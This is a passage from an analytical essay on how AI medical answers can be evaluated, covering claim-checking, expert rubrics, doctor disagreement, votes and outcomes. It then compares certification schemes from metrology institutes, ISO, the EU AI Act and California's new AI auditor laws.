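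In 380 such pairs, the checker identified the inserted error as a claim 88.7% of the time and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those cases, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been right. Length could explain many of the others, because a checker that wrongly flags 4% of true claims would flag something in 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56% of replies that make 20 claims, all true.

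A claim can also be true but lack support in the chosen source. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, built a test question from the published case of a 28-year-old woman whose repeated pancreatitis stopped after her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They had Google's Gemini check the possible answers against the drug's US label, which covers only approved uses. Gemini wrongly accepted the answer that the drug would be ineffective. When they attached the case report, it chose the correct answer, that the drug would be effective, with low certainty. It also correctly rejected the drug for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol, so the error came mainly from the source rather than the model's reasoning.

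Checking the claims in an answer cannot reveal what the answer omits, and Farrow and colleagues did not include omissions in this test. Checking claims also cannot establish whether advice based on true claims is good. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman whose legs were swollen as a side effect of her heart drug, diltiazem. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced furosemide, the drug she was taking for the swelling. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites clinical guidelines, recommended more furosemide. The man with the cough could get similarly bad advice if his cough were a side effect of his tablets and a reply recommended a cough syrup, even if every claim about the syrup was correct.

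### Expert rubrics

A rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, can cover omissions because its writers decide in advance what a good reply contains. For HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether a reply meets each criterion. A rubric for the cough might give 8 points for advising a visit to the doctor, 6 for listing warning signs and 5 for asking about medicines, and subtract 9 for recommending antibiotics. The reply earns 14 of the 19 available points, or 0.74. If the paracetamol limit in the reply is changed to 8 grams, the score is still 0.74, because no criterion covers the dose.

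Farrow and colleagues found that a tie between the two versions was the most common result across three medical benchmarks. For their claim-checking test, they chose 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. Their main measure was the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means that the rubric doesn't separate the versions. HealthBench scored 0.599. A later set for clinicians, HealthBench Professional, was close to 0.5, perhaps because it has about two criteria per question instead of eleven. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error could change a diagnosis or the patient's care. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds were among the errors that reviewers most agreed were serious and that the rubrics detected least.

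The physicians who write a rubric cannot foresee every number a model might get wrong. In a separate experiment with more specific rubrics, removing the criteria that checked particular facts lowered the same measure from 0.79 to 0.66 on the hardest errors and raised the share of ties from 4% to 39%. Farrow and colleagues also tried adding a criterion for each kind of error they had inserted. With these criteria, the grader caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but it often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

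Detecting a single error in a long answer is a hard test for a rubric. A rubric that misses the error may still rank a more accurate model above a less accurate one, because their answers differ in many places. That ranking helps a hospital choosing a model more than it helps a man who has just read that an unsafe dose of 8 grams is safe.

HealthBench's successors differ in how they add up points and where they get their criteria. In HealthBench, points for one criterion can make up for missing another, but *ClinConsensus* (2026), a set of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases with 30 criteria each, requires a reply to cover enough criteria to reach a threshold. *GAPS* (2025) derives its criteria from clinical guidelines, on the grounds that HealthBench's physicians did not clearly explain their weights or link them to medical evidence. Kaul and Khurshid think rubrics already depend too much on guidelines.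 They traced about 86% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional to a passage in a guideline or similar document, whereas large studies find that doctors follow guidelines only 55 to 60% of the time. Some departures from guidelines come from ignorance or habit, but others may be sensible adjustments to the patient, which a rubric built from guidelines would mark down.

A rubric written for one country could also mark good advice wrong in another. Britain's National Health Service advises people to see a doctor about a cough that has lasted more than three weeks, while India's tuberculosis programme tests people after two. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) classified HealthBench by its fit with Japanese medicine and found that the topics often carried over but the standards for a good answer depended heavily on local norms. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025), which applied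 HealthBench to a chatbot for sexual and reproductive health, proposes keeping it as the base and adding checks marked with a region and a date. This would resemble NIST's requirement to record the reference as it stood at the time of the comparison.

### Pooled judgement and disagreement

Experts can also answer or grade directly instead of writing criteria, and an evaluator can pool the results. For *WHBench* (2026), a set of questions on women's health, four to six experts answered each question without seeing one another's replies. Pooling cancels out individual mistakes but not errors the experts share, as with the two institutes that bought their cells from the same supplier.

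Pooled judgement often means only two people. For part of HealthBench, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from doctors on whether a reply met a criterion, and concluded that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid looked at the 5,105 cases about factual accuracy, each graded by GPT-4.1 and two doctors. All three agreed in 66.2% of them. If those unanimous verdicts are right, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2%, if it is wrong in all the other cases, to 100%, if it is right in all of them. The doctors would be about 88% accurate at the first extreme and 78.5% at the second. Both extremes are implausible, but neither can be ruled out from the labels alone.

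Two doctors might disagree about the cough reply because one misread it, because the question leaves out whether the man smokes, or because one worries more about needless appointments. Only the misreading is an error in the reference. The other disagreements come from missing information in the question and from doctors' different attitudes to risk.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to separate the causes of disagreement between doctors, who split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Differences in doctors' general strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Doctors split on 28.0% of cases where other doctors had labelled the question as lacking context or ambiguously worded. They split on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself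 had been labelled uncertain, and on 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

This suggests that doctors can agree on how to answer a question that medicine hasn't settled, for example by saying that it hasn't, but find it harder to agree on advice for a patient they know too little about. Still, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. No doctor graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the variation came from individual doctors grading inconsistently. It could be a lot, since in one study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists rereading borderline breast biopsies agreed with themselves only 53% of the time.

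JCGM's vocabulary calls the part of the uncertainty that comes from the question "definitional uncertainty". It arises because the description of what to measure contains only so much detail, and no instrument can reduce the total uncertainty below it. "What should a man with a six-week cough do?" has a large definitional uncertainty. Adding that he has never smoked and started an ACE inhibitor two months ago would probably bring the doctors' verdicts much closer together.

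Disagreement also affects confidence calibration, because someone has to decide which answers count as correct. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022), Baan, Aziz, Plank and Fernández criticised the usual practice of counting the majority's choice as correct. They used data in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from another. Suppose, similarly, that 60 of 100 doctors would accept the cough reply. Under majority rule the reply is simply correct, so a model that states 60% on many such replies looks 40 points underconfident, although it matches the doctors exactly. Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the whole spread of human judgements, using its frequencies, ranking and entropy. If the model gives the reply 90%, half the sum of the absolute differences is

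½ (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|) = 0.3

Later work accepts that people can differ for good reasons but treats some differences as mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked annotators to explain each label and later to judge whether the explanations, including their own, were valid. A label could then count as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer considered their explanation valid.

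In medical advice, the share of doctors who accept a reply is a reasonable target when the question is whether the reply suits a patient with an unclear history. It is a bad target for the dose, because 8 grams is too much even if 40 of 100 doctors overlook it. Estimating this share also takes many judges. If 60% of doctors would accept a reply, two doctors chosen at random both accept it 36% of the time, both reject it 16% of the time and disagree 48% of the time. HealthBench has two graders for 94% of its cases, which is far too few to estimate the share for any single case.

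### Votes and outcomes

Users can also judge answers themselves. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings, usually on a scale where a lead of d points means a winning probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. If 55% of 1,000 voters prefer one model, the sampling margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way.

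The votes measure what voters prefer, which is close to the right reference for tone. Kaul and Khurshid, who otherwise distrust opinion as a reference, accept people as the ultimate judges of empathy. But a voter with a cough probably can't tell that 8 grams of paracetamol is dangerous, and may prefer the reply that sounds more certain. Ratings also depend on how companies use the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. If the ratings of ten equally good versions scatter by 10 points, the highest-rated one will look about 15 points better than it is.

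A patient's later outcome, such as whether the man's cough clears up, can serve as a reference that doesn't depend on opinion. Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI should rely on such outcomes much more. Starting from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, they found 16 reusable benchmarks about treatment that used real patients' outcomes. Among the 789 evaluations that nominally concerned treatment, 88.9% relied on guidelines or human opinion.

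One patient's recovery is weak evidence about the advice, though, because most coughs clear up whatever people do. A trial could give some patients the model's advice and others the usual care. If 90% recovered within eight weeks under usual care and 92% with the model's advice, researchers would need about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, they might miss a rare harm, such as a delayed diagnosis of lung cancer. The trial would also measure the effect of the model's advice overall, not the quality of any single reply.

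Kaul and Khurshid suggest a cheaper way to use outcomes, in which models predict the results of completed trials. Those results give a reference for claims such as "this drug works better than that one", as long as they were not in the training data. Kaul and Khurshid concede that trials can be small, lose patients, enroll people unlike those who later take the drug, and show only the average effect. They answer that a trial's design is known, so analysts can often allow for its biases.

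### Standards by convention

The table compares the candidates on the four conditions in the argument's first premise.

| Candidate | Fixed property | Stable value | Stated uncertainty | Accepted by a community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked against a source | Yes, "supported by this edition" | Until the source changes | Possible, from the checker's error rates | As widely as the source |
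| Expert rubric | The score, yes; good advice, no | The criteria, yes; a model grader's verdicts may vary | Seldom | Often only locally |
| Pooled expert judgement | Only if the question describes the patient well | Changes with the panel and with medicine | Possible with many judges | Often, among professionals |
| Preference votes | Yes, what these voters prefer | Changes with the voters | Yes, for sampling | Widely, for popularity |
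| Later outcomes | Yes, such as recovery in eight weeks | Yes, once recorded | Yes, from a trial | Yes, but for groups of patients |

A metrologist could reply that the gaps in the table don't rule out a reference, because many accepted references, such as the Mohs scale and WHO's units for clotting factors, rest on agreement too. According to Possolo and colleagues, NIST's reference for some quantities is a national standard defined by a conventionally stated method. Engineers similarly define the Rockwell hardness of steel as the number obtained by pressing a diamond cone into it under a fixed load and converting the depth. The steel has no true Rockwell hardness apart from that procedure. By the same reasoning, a community could agree that a reply's score is whatever a certain rubric and grader give it.

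This reply defeats the objection that a reference based on agreement can't be a standard. But agreement is only part of what makes Rockwell hardness useful. Laboratories that test the same steel block also get nearly the same number, and engineers know from experience which numbers suit a knife blade or an axle. WHO's units help doctors because the dose in units predicts how well blood will clot. Medical rubrics lack both this consistency and this link to results. Doctors disagree on more than a fifth of HealthBench verdicts, and nobody has shown how much better a patient fares for a given gain in rubric points. A conventional standard for open-ended advice is possible, but existing rubrics don't yet provide one.

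### When the rubric becomes the target

A rubric that works on test answers may not rank real ones correctly. Laboratory medicine has the same problem with reference materials. Processed serum can behave differently from a patient's fresh blood in an analyser, so two analysers may agree on the reference material but disagree on patients. Metrologists call a material commutable when the relation between two methods' results is the same for the material as for real samples. Researchers could test whether a rubric is commutable by comparing its ranking of several models with the ranking from careful medical review, first on the benchmark's conversations and then on messages from real patients.

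HealthBench scores may not match how much an answer helps real patients. Fierce Healthcare reports that OpenAI produced the benchmark's conversations by synthetic generation and adversarial testing, and selected them for difficulty. A rubric with many criteria may also reward length. In OpenAI's early tests, unaided doctors' answers scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. In *WHBench*, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while typical model replies ran to 200 to 500. Doctors may have left out things that matter, but the user research in *Beyond the Rubric* found that people with limited literacy preferred brief, clear next steps and warnings to detailed guidance, especially when a problem was urgent. A rubric could therefore rank a long reply above a short one that would help the patient more.

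Developers can also train models on rubric scores. Farrow and colleagues cite two projects in which this raised scores on HealthBench, and another study in which it made answers more complete but less factual. Such training doesn't penalise errors that the rubric misses. A model trained on the cough rubric might improve by learning to list every warning sign and always ask about medicines, but become no more careful about doses. Keeping some criteria secret would help, and so would checking claims separately, because a claim checker can catch errors that the rubric's writers didn't think of.

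### What a stated confidence could mean

Suppose the model ends its three paragraphs with "confidence 85%". For the eye drops, the percentage referred to a single answer that was right or wrong, but here there is no single event for it to refer to. Sampling many replies and measuring their agreement, as Sem-ECE does for short answers, wouldn't solve this. Wang, Xiao and colleagues still grade the most common answer against a reference answer, and the cough question doesn't have one.

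The 85% could mean that each claim in the reply has an 85% chance of being true, or that the whole reply has an 85% chance of containing no false claim. If a reply makes 12 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95¹² ≈ 54%. The 85% could also be the chance that a named grader, using a named rubric, would score the reply above some threshold, the share of doctors who would accept it, or the chance that a patient who follows the advice will recover within eight weeks. The same reply might deserve 54% in one sense, 90% in another and 60% in a third, and a developer could test each figure against counts.

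The man can't tell from 85% alone which of these it is, so neither he nor anyone else could check whether it was well calibrated. Separate figures would be more useful to him. The model might give 99% for the paracetamol limit, 95% for the usual length of a cough, and no figure for the cause of his cough until he says which tablets he takes.

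## Who certifies AI systems and what the certificates cover

Even if a model gave the man with the cough confidence figures of 99% for the paracetamol limit and 95% for the usual length of a cough, he would have only the developer's assurance that those figures were reliable. The nurse has better grounds to trust her thermometer, because outsiders have checked it, the laboratory that calibrated it and the national standards behind both. Metrology institutes, standards organisations and governments have started to set up similar checks for AI, and some already issue certificates.

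To judge an AI system's certificate, a buyer needs to know what the examiner looked at, what reference they used, who recognises them as competent, and whether two examiners ever test the same system and compare results.

### Metrology institutes

JCGM writes guides that others adopt and does not certify anything itself. ISO told JCGM's January 2026 meeting that 747 ISO standards refer to the guide to uncertainty and 454 to the vocabulary, so anything JCGM writes about AI could spread widely. Its uncertainty working group held the November 2025 workshop on AI to find out what it could contribute. The group noted the need for shared terms and the relevance of uncertainty when AI is used for classification or for examination in the draft vocabulary's sense. Examples are naming a heart rhythm and perhaps answering "four weeks", but uncertainty is harder to apply to a page of advice.

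BIPM's *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology* describes a workshop for the heads of national metrology institutes. Agnès Delaborde of LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, spoke there about controlling generative AI through metrology and stressed the importance of certifying models. Tobias Schäffter of PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, spoke about the need for reference data and standard metrics.

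Since 2021, LNE has offered a certificate for the processes a company uses to design, develop, evaluate and maintain its AI systems. Auditors compare these processes with requirements that LNE drew up. A certificate is therefore evidence that the company has a sound procedure for testing its models. It doesn't include any model's test scores, and two models from one certified company could differ greatly in accuracy.

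PTB runs a service called TraCIM that does check answers, though those of conventional programs. It supplies test data for software that turns raw measurements into results. For example, a program might fit a circle to 50 points where a machine touched a metal ring. PTB can construct test points for which it already knows the correct radius, then compare the program's radius with it. This works because each set of points has one best-fitting circle.

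In *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*, Zeuner and Couvreur (2025) of METAS, the Swiss metrology institute, report finding no public initiative for qualifying AI applications in measuring systems. They suggest that a scheme for AI could build on TraCIM. Their own proposal, which is still under development, has 15 test steps, in which an examiner would look at the operating environment, the AI's behaviour and the user's competence at each of five stages from design to disposal. At each step, the examiner would check whether the manufacturer has protected a list of properties. The general list is transparency, fairness, beneficence, accountability and privacy, and for a measuring application the manufacturer might add reproducible output with a reliably low uncertainty.

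The reference in this scheme comes largely from the manufacturer. Zeuner and Couvreur would let whoever pays for the test supply the list of requirements, because AI products change faster than standards can be written. Manufacturers could also give their own interpretation of less technical properties such as transparency, and an accredited body could then certify the result. Two pharmacy chatbots might both be certified as transparent, one because it cites a leaflet and the other because its developer publishes a description of the training data. The scheme also includes a check that the application gives the desired answers to given sets of data. This check would catch a wrong answer about how long eye drops can be used if the manufacturer had included that question and the right answer in the list.

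NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* makes the broadest case for involving these institutes. NPL argues that they are independent, backed by governments, not in competition with the companies they would test, and experienced in tracing results back to a standard. They could provide reference data sets and test AI systems throughout the systems' development and use. But NPL also says that institutes have far less money and fewer staff than large technology companies, and that most lack expertise in the social effects of AI. It therefore thinks that continuing conformity assessment of AI algorithms, the regular work of a certifier, probably belongs with regulators or specialist bodies. NPL plans an on-demand service giving confidence in "specific aspects of" AI systems. The AI projects it describes concern heart arrhythmias, mammograms,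 wearable sensors and pollen, and none involves free text.

In the United States, NIST's AI 800 series offers guidance on topics such as managing the risk that people misuse powerful models and running benchmark tests of language models. Developers can follow this guidance, but NIST doesn't certify their compliance.

### China's plan

In May 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the National Development and Reform Commission released a guideline for building an AI metrology system. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) lists the guideline's six areas as foundational support, general technology, core technology, metrological technical standards, the metrology service industry, and "intelligent empowerment of metrology". The last presumably means using AI to measure things, while the others seem to be about measuring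 AI. Language models do not appear in any of the six headings.

The guideline is a plan for developing capabilities, and a buyer can't yet get a certificate under it. SAMR could move faster than NPL, though, because it oversees China's national metrology institute as well as the country's standards, certification and accreditation authorities. The same agency would then set the reference and both supervise and accredit the examiners, so comparisons with institutes abroad would be especially valuable as an outside check.

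### Management standards and the EU's AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. Certification bodies audit organisations against it, and accreditation bodies can accredit those certifiers, so both the standard and the certifiers' credentials are fairly clear. The audit examines the organisation, much as in ISO 9001, which a factory can satisfy while producing untraceable results. Zeuner and Couvreur call such management guidelines a good approach but say the actual properties of the managed systems may remain unclear.

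A related document, ISO/IEC TR 42106, covers benchmarking the quality of AI systems. It is a technical report, which contains information but no requirements, so certifiers cannot certify against it.

Under ISO/IEC 17025, an accreditation body can recognise a laboratory as competent to carry out a named test, which could in principle be a benchmark for a language model. The laboratory's report would then be good evidence that it ran the benchmark properly. If the answer key were wrong on a third of the items, the score would be misleading even if the laboratory had run the benchmark properly.

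The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with system performance. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Developers must declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Under the same article, the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods together with bodies such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities". Until those exist, the developer largely chooses the metric. The developer also carries out the conformity assessment for most high-risk uses, although an outside body examines many medical devices.

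The pharmacist could learn from such a declaration that a model answered 92% of some set of questions correctly. Article 15 doesn't mention stated confidence, so the developer doesn't have to report whether the answers the model gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

### California's auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on who may audit AI. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" under AB 1405 without registering with the state. Registered auditors must be independent of the company they audit, and must give it a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, auditors also may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. Each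 report must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, and any measures to correct deficiencies.

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary rank for auditors, the independent verification organisation (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency designates auditors as IVOs if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing metrics for that purpose. The chaptered text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" necessary for compliance with state law. An auditor might check whether a company has the safety procedures that a state law requires and whether staff follow them. The audit result would not change if the pharmacy's model gave a wrong period for every bottle of eye drops, unless a state law required controls against that error.

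IVOs may look beyond controls to risks such as wrong medical advice, but the law leaves the choice of reference standards to them. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant qualifies, taking existing standards into account. An earlier version of the bill defined an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law does not use the term. The agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. It must also align its procedures with existing audit standards, as far as practicable, to make results more comparable, but the law does not require two IVOs to examine the same model.

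SB 813 does not require companies to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The certificate therefore has some legal value even though nobody yet knows how well it predicts harm.

Nine days later Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought the deadlines forward. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and set up the registry by 1 December 2027. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November on placing IVOs inside the laboratories of large developers, having them verify the developers' safety reports, requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, and widening the list of incidents that companies must report.

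*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the agency's report, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. It also recommends independent testing throughout training, development and use, and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, advised on the report. Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would turn the standards into test procedures, carry out continuing assessments, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations are not binding, but legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

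Adopting the recommendations would make audits compulsory, and the state would provide the reference. The standards would cover safety, security and transparency, so a wrong answer about eye drops would breach them only if the state treated bad medical advice as a safety matter. Each IVO would write its own test procedures from the same standard, so two IVOs could still reach different verdicts on the same model.

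Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes a new state programme at Binghamton University, in which more than 80 scientists will test advanced AI systems and advise officials. For now they can study only what companies make public, and the programme is meant to supply evidence rather than certificates.

| Scheme | What the examiner looks at | Reference | Who recognises the examiner | Two examiners on one system |
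|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of a thermometer, for comparison | The thermometer's indications | Standards traceable to the kelvin | Accreditation bodies | Yes, laboratories and institutes run comparisons |
| LNE's process certificate | How a company develops and tests AI | LNE's requirements | LNE is a national institute | LNE is the only examiner |
| PTB's TraCIM | A program's results on test data | Results known in advance | PTB is a national institute | Possible, since others can compute the same results |
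| METAS's proposal | Properties on the manufacturer's list | The manufacturer's requirements | An accreditation body | Not part of the proposal |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The standard | Accreditation bodies | Not required |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Accuracy of a high-risk system | Mostly metrics the developer chooses | Often nobody, as the developer assesses itself | Not required |
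| California's registered auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | State law and the standards the auditor applies | The state's registry | Not required |
| California's IVOs | Risks of a system or model | Benchmarks and metrics the IVO proposes | The Government Operations Agency | Not required |

### Comparing two examiners

The last column matters because a comparison can reveal errors that no single examiner would notice. When two laboratories measure the same object, metrologists often judge their agreement by dividing the difference between the results by the combined margin:

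Eₙ = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results, and U₁ and U₂ are their margins at about 95% confidence. A value between −1 and 1 counts as agreement.

Suppose two auditors each put 400 questions about medicines to the same model. One marks 82% of the answers acceptable and the other 74%. Counting only the chance in the choice of questions, the margins are 3.8 and 4.4 percentage points, so

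Eₙ = 8 / √(3.8² + 4.4²) ≈ 1.4

Chance in the choice of questions doesn't readily explain the gap, so the auditors would have to look for another cause, such as a stricter grader, harder questions or a different instruction to the model. They might find something neither could have found alone, for example that one grader failed every reply that didn't mention a pharmacist. They would then know that their margins of 3.8 and 4.4 points were too narrow, because neither allowed for the choice of grader.

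Examiners have compared their tests of the same AI model at least once, outside the certification schemes. In a November 2024 pilot, government AI safety institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in how they set up the tests could change the results. An auditor's customer in California will have no record of how closely auditors agree, of the kind that exists for the standards of national metrology institutes.

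### Whether any certificate covers an answer

None of the schemes in the table certifies that an open-ended answer is true, or that the confidence attached to it is well calibrated. Nobody in metrology certifies individual outputs in advance either, so a fair test is whether an institution vouches for a system's answers in general. PTB does so for programs that fit circles, and regulators have done so for some AI systems with a short list of possible outputs.

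In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Its two main answers are that the patient should see an eye specialist or should be tested again in a year. A trial with 900 patients compared the program's answers with the judgement of specialists at a separate reading centre. The program caught about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

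Those rates alone don't give a patient the probability that her result is right, because that also depends on the mix of patients, just as a model's corrected confidence depends on the mix of questions. If 20% of a clinic's patients have the disease, about 69% of the positive results are correct. If 5% have it, about 31% are. A clinic can calculate these figures because it can estimate how common the disease is among its patients. A user of a general-purpose chatbot has neither the error rates for her kind of question nor a count of how often the chatbot gets such questions wrong.

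Some approvals cover products that write free text. Prof. Valmed, a German program that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions from a collection of vetted documents, obtained European certification as a medical device in 2025. The certification covers a stated purpose and rests on the manufacturer's quality system, technical file and clinical evidence. The users are doctors, who can look at the source documents. Also in 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help clients recover small debts. The regulator noted that the system would not propose case law, where language models are prone to invent references, and that named solicitors would remain accountable for its work.

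In both cases the institution made free text acceptable by limiting what the product may do and keeping a professional responsible. This helps protect clients and patients, but neither approval certifies that a given share of the answers is correct, and a developer could not use either one to recalibrate the model's stated confidence.

### Should somebody build a certifier now?

Supporters of AB 1405 compared AI audits with financial audits. At a hearing on the bill, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, said business would not work without audited financial statements, according to Citizen Portal. The comparison is helpful because most investors can't inspect a company's books, just as a pharmacist can't put thousands of test questions to a model before buying it, so every buyer benefits if one examiner does the work properly.

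An accountant can check a shop's recorded takings against its bank statement. For the eye drops, an auditor can use the manufacturer's leaflet in the same way. For the six-week cough there is no comparable document, so an auditor would have to rely on a rubric or a panel whose own reliability is uncertain.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 at the same hearing. Its representative called the bill "premature", saying that AI auditing lacks objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without them would lead to inconsistent audits and cause distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its concern about consistency is sound. Registration shows that an auditor has supplied the required information and accepted the rules on independence, but not that two registered auditors would get the same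 result.

A supporter can answer that good standards often develop from early, imperfect examinations, as the fixed points of thermometry did. If California allowed no audits until a standard was settled, auditors would never gain the experience needed to write one.

I find this answer convincing for auditing as a practice, but much less so for certificates with legal weight. Under SB 813, an audit may help a developer defend itself in court even if the IVO's chosen benchmark had little to do with the harm, whereas an eighteenth-century thermometer that was two degrees out gave its maker no such help. The state could avoid much of this problem by having several auditors test the same few models and publishing how their results differ before attaching legal consequences to audits.

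Payment is another difficulty. SB 813 lets an IVO take money from the company it examines, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but the company can still choose a different auditor the next year. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. One of the November recommendations is that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself. That would remove much of the pressure, though auditors would still need access that only the company can give.

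Certification already looks feasible for questions with checkable answers. Suppose a metrology institute tested a model on questions about storing medicines, using dated leaflets as the reference. It would need about 400 answers given at 90% confidence to estimate, to within 3 percentage points, what share of them are correct, since 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.03. At 50% confidence it would need about 1,100. Checking 2,000 answers against the leaflets would take one person about 170 hours, at five minutes each. A second institute could repeat the test with its own questions, and the two could compare their results.

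The certificate would name the model version, the kind of question, the edition of the leaflets and an expiry date. Developers replace models often, and Zeuner and Couvreur warn that AI applications can change their behaviour soon after they enter service. The institute would therefore have to repeat the test with new questions several times a year. This would be a serious cost for an organisation with NPL's resources, which may explain why NPL would leave the regular work to others.

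Such a certifier could also refuse to certify some of a model's answers, just as NIST refuses to certify a plant's identity when the evidence falls short of its top grade. For example, an institute could certify a model's answers about storing eye drops and its statements of maximum doses, but not its advice about a cough.
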